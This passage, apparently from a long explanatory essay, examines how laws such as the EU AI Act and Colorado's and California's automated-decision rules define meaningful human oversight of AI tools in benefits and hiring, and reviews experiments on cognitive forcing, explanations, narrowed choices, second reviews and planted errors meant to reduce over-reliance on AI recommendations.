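Eva's disconnected button would plainly fail Article 14, because she can't reverse anything. Carla's agency would probably breach Article 26, which requires it to give her authority and support. But the Act is less useful in Ben's case. It requires the vendor and the agency to put him in a position to oversee the system, and they have done so, since he has the time and the power to open the file.

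Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological bias. It requires that people be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but awareness helped the students in Skitka's flight simulator only modestly. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use the system. They want technical standards to draw on the research and to hold both providers and deployers accountable, so an agency that gives officers six minutes per file would be accountable for that limit.

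For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation guards against each reviewer leaving the checking to the other.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. Until then, a European applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

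Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives a one-sentence definition of meaningful oversight. The EDPS came closer in 2025 by describing oversight as an activity in which people monitor the system, evaluate its output and intervene when needed, with enough information and real power to change the result. On this view, a reviewer's presence does not prove meaningful oversight, so an auditor would have to look for signs of evaluation and intervention. When governments pledged in November 2026 to keep AI under human control, they did not define the term.

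### Colorado's presumption

Under Colorado's new rules, the starting assumption is that a score influenced whoever saw it. The state passed an AI anti-discrimination law in 2024 but never put it into effect, and the governor signed a replacement in May 2026. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the replacement requires organisations to notify people about automated decision tools and to disclose more after an adverse outcome. The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

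An agency or employer must first determine whether the law covers its tool. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the tool must process personal data and produce an output that someone uses to "make, guide or assist" an important decision about a person. Decisions about public benefits and jobs both count. The Colorado General Assembly's statute excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for human review.

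The law may therefore not cover a tool that leaves the hospital letter out of its summary of Felix's file, even though the omission determines the outcome of his case.

For tools of the relevant kind, the next question is whether the output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the adopted text, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume material influence if the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about someone and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision.

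The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes that this person:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out their own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the organisation made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

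The rules illustrate this with a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it. For a benefits office, this would distinguish Ana from Ben, as long as Ana's agency kept a record of what she read.

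If the presumption stands, the organisation must explain the tool's role to the rejected person within 30 days. The person can then request more information, due within 15 days, or a human review of the decision. The organisation has 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. Zweifel-Keegan adds that people can correct inaccurate personal data but not scores or predictions. Felix could presumably correct the entry "no reason given" for his missed appointments, but he couldn't ask the agency to amend its estimate of his reliability.

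The ban on AI assistance in these reviews could strain an agency that has let its capacity run down. Suppose the agency with ten officers refuses 1,000 of the 4,000 claims it decides each week, and that deciding a claim by hand takes 45 minutes. If 5 percent of the refused applicants ask for a review, the reviews take 37.5 hours a week, or about one officer's time. At 20 percent, they take 150 hours, or the time of nearly four of the ten officers.

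### How well the Colorado test measures influence

Time, authority and independent information closely match the conditions for a substantive choice. An officer who has all three is well placed to judge a claim, but the recommendation may still shift her judgement. The Greek teachers had all they needed to mark the exercise themselves, so an organisation could probably have rebutted Colorado's presumption on their behalf. Yet a harsh suggestion misled them more when they thought it came from an AI. The rebuttal shows that someone could have judged independently and did some of the work, but not that the score had no effect.

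Counting overrides as evidence of meaningful involvement has the same weakness as using the override rate, because it doesn't distinguish careful overrides from random ones. This matters less when overrides are one item of evidence among several, but an organisation might still be tempted to collect a few for its records.

### Whether Colorado can enforce its rules

The rules were still not final in early December, according to Staney. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, organisations have 60 days to fix a violation, and rejected applicants get no new right to sue. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool's use in a decision, not whether anyone discriminated.

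A court order currently prevents enforcement as well. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on its side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports their argument that the law violated developers' right to free speech by forcing them to build the state's views on diversity into their products. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued in April with the state's agreement, bars the attorney general from starting any enforcement or investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, including this one.

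The order postpones enforcement and also protects conduct in the meantime. If an employer ignores the rules in January and the court decides in March, the state can't later pursue the employer for the January conduct. xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to make its request, so the deadline is 17 December if 19 November counts as final adoption.

### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but cover far fewer arrangements. They apply only when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which means making a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires that reviewers understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it alongside other relevant information, and be free to decide differently as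 a result.

This resembles Colorado's list of rebuttal evidence, but California does not presume that a score mattered just because someone saw it. The regulations also leave out public benefits, and they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Where they apply, they go further than Colorado's by generally requiring a business to let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

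| Law | When its rules on automated decisions apply | What the person usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No meaningful human involvement, or another organisation draws strongly on an automated score | No such decision without an exception, and then human intervention and a chance to contest it |
| UK Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | Notice, a chance to make representations, and human intervention |
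| California | No reviewer who understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | Notice, and either an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Colorado | The output materially influences the decision, which the rules presume if the organisation reviewed it | Notice, an explanation, correction of data, and human review |

### Objections from business and from privacy groups

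The technology industry's main complaint is that Colorado's threshold is too low. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), a letter from a trade association of communications and technology companies, contrasts it with California's requirement that the technology replace or substantially replace a human decision. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects to an October draft that applied the presumption when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the final decision was "consistent with the outcome" it pointed to. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool.

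He is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence. If an officer and a system each answer 95 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, they will agree about 90 percent of the time even if she never sees its answers. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the organisation must have reviewed the output, and a decision that departs from the output counts as evidence in the organisation's favour.

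However, a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the organisation has the logs, the training records and the reviewer. The Chamber also warns that the draft would weaken the incentive to review cases at all. That could happen if rebutting the presumption cost more than accepting it, because an employer might then send out the notices and stop paying people to read applications. But an employer that can rebut the presumption avoids those duties, so it has a reason to review cases carefully and keep records of the review.

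Business groups also wanted more time. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, because the attorney general had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjusted. Six weeks between the rules' adoption and the law's start is very little time for an employer that has never recorded how its managers make decisions.

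Privacy groups had the opposite worry. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, called the October proposals a positive step but told the attorney general's hearing that many of them would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The rebuttal is one way this could happen. A company could have recruiters tick a box saying they had independently reviewed each application, and give them a time allowance that looked adequate on paper. A regulator that investigated could check the ticked boxes against the software's record of which files the recruiters opened, but rejected candidates can't sue under the law to force an investigation.

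### Whether oversight laws protect bad systems

Green (2022) reviewed 41 government policies on human oversight and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, since they tend to follow bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argues that the policies do harm, because promising that a human will catch mistakes makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. In his view, the policies also shift responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose a system to the staff who use it.

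Suppose a legislator asks whether a benefits system with a 10 percent error rate is good enough, the agency replies that an officer reviews every case, and the discussion ends there. Nobody has shown that officers catch even one in ten of the system's errors. If they don't, the legal requirement for a reviewer has helped the agency deploy a system that the legislator might otherwise have rejected.

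The record of the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County is evidence against the first part of Green's argument, although he regards that case as an exception. His claim about legitimacy is a plausible account of how agencies defend their purchases, but it is harder to test because nobody has compared how often governments adopt faulty systems with and without an oversight requirement.

Another reply is that the law needn't rely on the reviewer alone. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data and achieve appropriate accuracy. An agency that cited its officers as an excuse for a 10 percent error rate would leave those duties unmet. This answers Green only if regulators enforce those duties as seriously as human review. They may not, because a missing reviewer is much easier to spot than a biased dataset.

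In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux accepts much of the criticism of human reviewers, including that they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He also finds that the AI Act gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective. In response, he borrows from democratic theory the idea that institutions should check officials instead of trusting them to be reliable, so the people who oversee AI would also need oversight.

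Dropping the requirement would not necessarily give Felix a better system either. An agency could keep the same software, dismiss the officers and save money, leaving Felix with nobody who has the power to reopen his file. People who think he is morally owed a human decision would object even if the error rate stayed the same.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that their planned oversight will work. The public or its representatives would then review that case and could reject it. Under such a rule, Poland's labour ministry would have had to show in advance that counsellors with about five minutes per interview could correct the profiles its software produced.

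## Designs and procedures meant to restore real choice, and how they tested

Green proposes requiring agencies to prove in advance that their oversight works. An agency would first have to say what the oversight should achieve, which might be more accurate decisions or officers who judge each claim for themselves. A remedy can achieve one without the other. If the system is better than the officers, teaching them to agree with it more often would raise accuracy but make their own judgement matter less. How reviewers respond to wrong advice is the clearest sign of whether they are judging independently.

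### Deciding before seeing the advice

An officer who reads the AI's recommendation first may never form her own view, so one remedy is to hide the recommendation until she has. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, any design that makes people think before they see or accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt snap judgements.

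Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs for AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others, depending on the design, decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

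| | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Explained advice, shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing its advice. This 19-point gain, on a quarter of the questions, should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. People using the forcing designs must therefore have done about 5 points worse when the AI was right, so judging more independently lost them roughly as much accuracy as it gained.

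The three forcing designs had similar effects, so making people wait half a minute for the advice worked about as well as having them decide first. People found these designs more complex than seeing the advice immediately. People also tended to perform worst on wrong advice when they liked and trusted the AI most, so an agency that chose its software by surveying its staff might well reject the version that helped.

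Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy demanding thinking improved more at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. But people who don't enjoy it improved almost as much at finding the right ingredient.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement became noticeably more likely to defer to it. Having clinicians form a judgement first may therefore reduce deference, but it won't necessarily make them right more often.

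A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 found no benefit from having physicians decide before seeing an AI's answer. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes the trial, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the AI's help. The researchers cut the AI's reliability from 90 percent to 60, then 50, then zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. In the final block, physicians who decided first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

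These physicians were using their own judgment. Every AI answer in the final block was wrong, so to score 58 percent they must have rejected more than half of them. Yet only 12.5 percent volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly. Many apparently corrected individual answers without concluding that the system had failed. In a benefits office, that would mean officers correcting some wrong refusals while nobody reported the fault that caused them.

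Deciding first may have failed because the physicians' first impressions were poor. The researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, and committing early to a reading of confusing evidence does little good. The trial also tested only one skill and an unusually abrupt failure, and 38 percent of the participants were still in training. Because there were so few physicians, the 13-point gap is better evidence that deciding first doesn't reliably help than that it does harm.

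Results elsewhere are just as uneven. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, reduced overreliance when people looked for the shortest path through a network and when they corrected spelling and grammar. In both tasks, people could check the suggestion against material in front of them, which they can't do when a benefits claim is missing an attachment.

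### Explaining the recommendation

Showing a system's reasoning should help reviewers spot its errors and answer for the reasons behind a decision. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't increase that gain, and they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

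*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

This fits the earlier example, in which a reading that took 10 units of effort was worthwhile only if the system's error rate was above 1.67 percent. If the explanation linked each claim to its source page, and this cut the effort to 3 units, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.5 percent. An explanation that contains only "two missed appointments, no reason given" saves the officer no effort, because she must still search the file for a reason. Links also wouldn't reveal a letter that the system had never processed.

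*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that tested written explanations of AI recommendations on people screening early-stage innovations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners evaluated 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

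Over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19 percent more likely to reach the verdict the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They relied on the AI more when it gave a rationale. They seem to have judged rationales partly by whether they were persuasive and consistent across the criteria, but a wrong rationale can be both.

Both groups with AI still outperformed the screeners who worked alone. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report on the research, adds that people may make worse decisions when recommendations come with explanations than when they don't, and that the AI persuaded evaluators to reject promising ideas that an expert panel had favoured. The explanations, which were supposed to support the screeners' own judgement, seem to have weakened it. The panel is an imperfect benchmark, however, since experts can also be wrong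 about which early ideas will succeed.

Telling reviewers where a system tends to fail may work better than telling them why it reached an answer. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing how the AI had done on earlier cases like the current one improved decisions, particularly when the AI was confident and wrong, but stating its overall accuracy did not. The participants didn't report understanding the system any better.

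If the system does worst on benefits claims with attachments, an officer could easily see which files to open from a note beside each of those claims. If she knew only that the system's overall error rate was low, she would have a reason to open none. To add these notes, the agency would need to have checked enough past claims to know where the system does worst.

### Narrowing the options

The remedies so far let the reviewer choose any action. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) limited which actions people could choose. Their 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds of a game in which they fought a forest fire on a ten-by-ten map. Each turn, the player put out one burning tile while the fire spread at random from the others.

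An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the player could choose only from the tiles that scored close to the best one. The others stayed visible but faded. With the scores rescaled so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, the game allowed an option if

score ≥ 1 − ε.

The player could choose any burning tile when ε was 1, but only the AI's top-ranked tile when ε was 0. The researchers also gave every option except the top-ranked one a small random boost, so that the allowed set would change smoothly with ε. This let them search efficiently for the best value of ε by trying a range of values, dropping those that did badly and testing the rest more finely.

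Players did best with ε at around 0.1, scoring about 30 percent better than players with a free choice and 2.3 percent better than the AI agent alone. The gain over the AI is small but notable, because the AI was far better than unaided players, and people who can overrule a better AI usually make the results worse. The restriction probably helped by blocking players' worst moves while letting them choose where the AI rated the moves similarly.

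Straitouri and colleagues describe ε as controlling "the level of human agency", which treats agency as the number of options a person has. On the fuller definition, the design still preserves some agency, because the player must choose from a set instead of approving a single recommendation, and whatever she picks takes effect. But if she is convinced that the AI has wrongly faded a tile, she can do nothing about it, much like Carla, the officer who can't override a refusal. People gave up the power to overrule the system and kept a smaller choice that they had to make themselves. Nobody measured whether they thought harder about that choice.

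The method also preserves that smaller choice only while having it improves the score. If the AI became so good that players added nothing, the best setting would be ε = 0, which would leave them only one option.

The difficulty comes sooner for a benefits officer. If she can only grant or refuse, one option scores 1 and the other 0, so almost any setting below 1 leaves her with a single choice. With a third option, such as asking for more information, she might keep two, but she would lose whichever the system ranked last. If that was granting the benefit, she couldn't grant it even if she had the hospital letter. An agency could guard against this by never letting the system remove the option to grant. Straitouri and colleagues tested the method only on a toy game, and they say it would need to account for safety and fairness before high-stakes use.

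### Making the case for each option

David carefully read the case for refusal, but it was one-sided, and he needed to see the other side. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that before a consequential step, an AI agent could present alternatives instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, and ask questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" These proposals have not been tested in a trial.

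If the agent made the best case for every option, reviewers would know what their real options were and would be less likely to disown their reasons later. This remedy suits questions with several defensible answers, such as whether a training course should count a job as a success only if it lasts a year, better than questions with one right answer. A fluent case for a wrong answer could mislead people who would otherwise have got it right. The agent would also still write every case, using the evidence it had managed to process. Researchers could test this remedy by repeating the farming trial with two-sided advice and measuring how far the 72-point flip rate fell.

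### Second reviews and planted errors

Two reviewers who each catch 60 percent of errors would together catch 84 percent if they worked independently, but in practice each may leave the work to the other. The second reviewer can judge independently only if she doesn't see the first one's decision. Preferably, she doesn't see the AI's recommendation either.

Having a colleague reread a random tenth of the files would largely avoid the incentive problem. If the first officer doesn't know which files will be reread, reading a file is worth her effort once the system's error rate exceeds about 1.8 percent, compared with 4.2 percent when the colleague rereads every file. The rereadings would catch few extra errors. The agency would mainly use them to learn how often the system and its officers are wrong.

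An agency could go further and have officers decide claims without seeing the recommendation, then send the claims on which the officer and the system disagree to a senior colleague. If officers are right 80 percent of the time and the system 95 percent, as in the earlier example, the senior colleague would get 23 claims in 100, and only one shared mistake would go unnoticed. This guarantees that officers make their own assessments, but it gives up most of the time the system saves, and it works less well if the officer and the system rely on the same incomplete file.

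Planting known errors can measure how well reviewers perform, and it may also improve their performance if they learn straight away what they missed. For the officer who feels only a tenth of the harm that a wrong refusal does, reading a file from a system that errs in 1.6 percent of cases is worth about 1 unit but takes 10 units of effort. If the agency plants errors in 5 percent of files, and missing one affects her appraisal enough to matter four times as much to her as missing a real error, reading a file is worth about 13 units. Since she can't tell which errors are planted, she has to read every file to find them, and applicants benefit from her attention.

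Neely recommends planting errors in this way and setting thresholds at which the system must hand cases over to people. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss an error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Neither reports a trial with working reviewers. The nearest evidence is Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which rewards and immediate feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, but the participants were solving puzzles rather than reviewing case files.

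Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are judged by it. Officers might become very good at finding the kind of error the agency tends to plant. Using the results in appraisals, as in the example, makes both problems worse.

### Protected time and practice without AI

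Giving Carla an hour and a supervisor who will let her say no would restore her real options more directly than any change to the software. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shorter shifts for high-stakes work, an end to output targets that discourage scrutiny, and barring people who benefit from an approval from serving as reviewers.

Real choice takes time, but more time wouldn't change what Ben does, who already has enough and doesn't open the file. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment reduced overreliance. But participants had the photograph in front of them and little else to do, whereas an officer made to wait that long might answer an email.

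Regular practice without AI is instead meant to keep officers able to judge a claim at all. Mitchell and colleagues propose such exercises, as well as rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Studies of skill loss give this only mixed support. Doctors at both the Polish and the Japanese centres regularly worked without AI, but unaided detection fell only at the Polish ones. Neither study compared doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who didn't.

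Practice would at least require little extra staff time. In the agency that decides 4,000 claims a week with ten officers, each officer could decide four claims a week by hand. Those 40 claims would take 30 hours instead of 4, so the agency would need about 6.5 percent more staff time. If officers made these decisions without seeing the recommendation, the same claims could also serve as the random second review.

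### Dividing the cases

All of these remedies try to keep a person attentive to a system that is usually right. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that this is the wrong job for people, because they become complacent about reliable machines. They thought high-stakes decisions should generally use algorithmic tools only where the tools are significantly better than people. They considered it most promising to divide the work so that people and machines each do the parts they do best. An agency that followed this advice would give some classes of claim entirely to the system and others entirely to officers.

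The pooled experiments on people and AI fit this idea, since combining the two helped when people were better at the task and hurt when the AI was better. In the benefits agency, the obvious way to divide the claims is by whether they have attachments. If a tenth of the 4,000 weekly claims have them, officers could decide those 400 by hand in 300 hours, well within the 400 hours they have. The system would decide the other 3,600 alone and get about 24 wrong. This division would reduce errors overall if officers got more than 90 percent of the claims with attachments right, which is the system's rate, but officers who have had no practice might not do that well.

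The officers would then meet all four conditions for a substantive choice in 400 cases, instead of making purely formal decisions in 4,000. Nobody would sign the other 3,600 as if they had decided them. In the EU, the agency would have to meet the requirements of Article 22 for those 3,600 decisions, requirements that an agency with token reviewers may have been avoiding.

The system would still have to sort the claims correctly. If it failed to detect an attachment, the file would go to the automated pile, where an officer would see it only if the applicant complained or it was picked for a random check. Officers who saw only difficult claims would also become less familiar with ordinary ones, so the agency could send them a small random share of ordinary claims without the recommendation.
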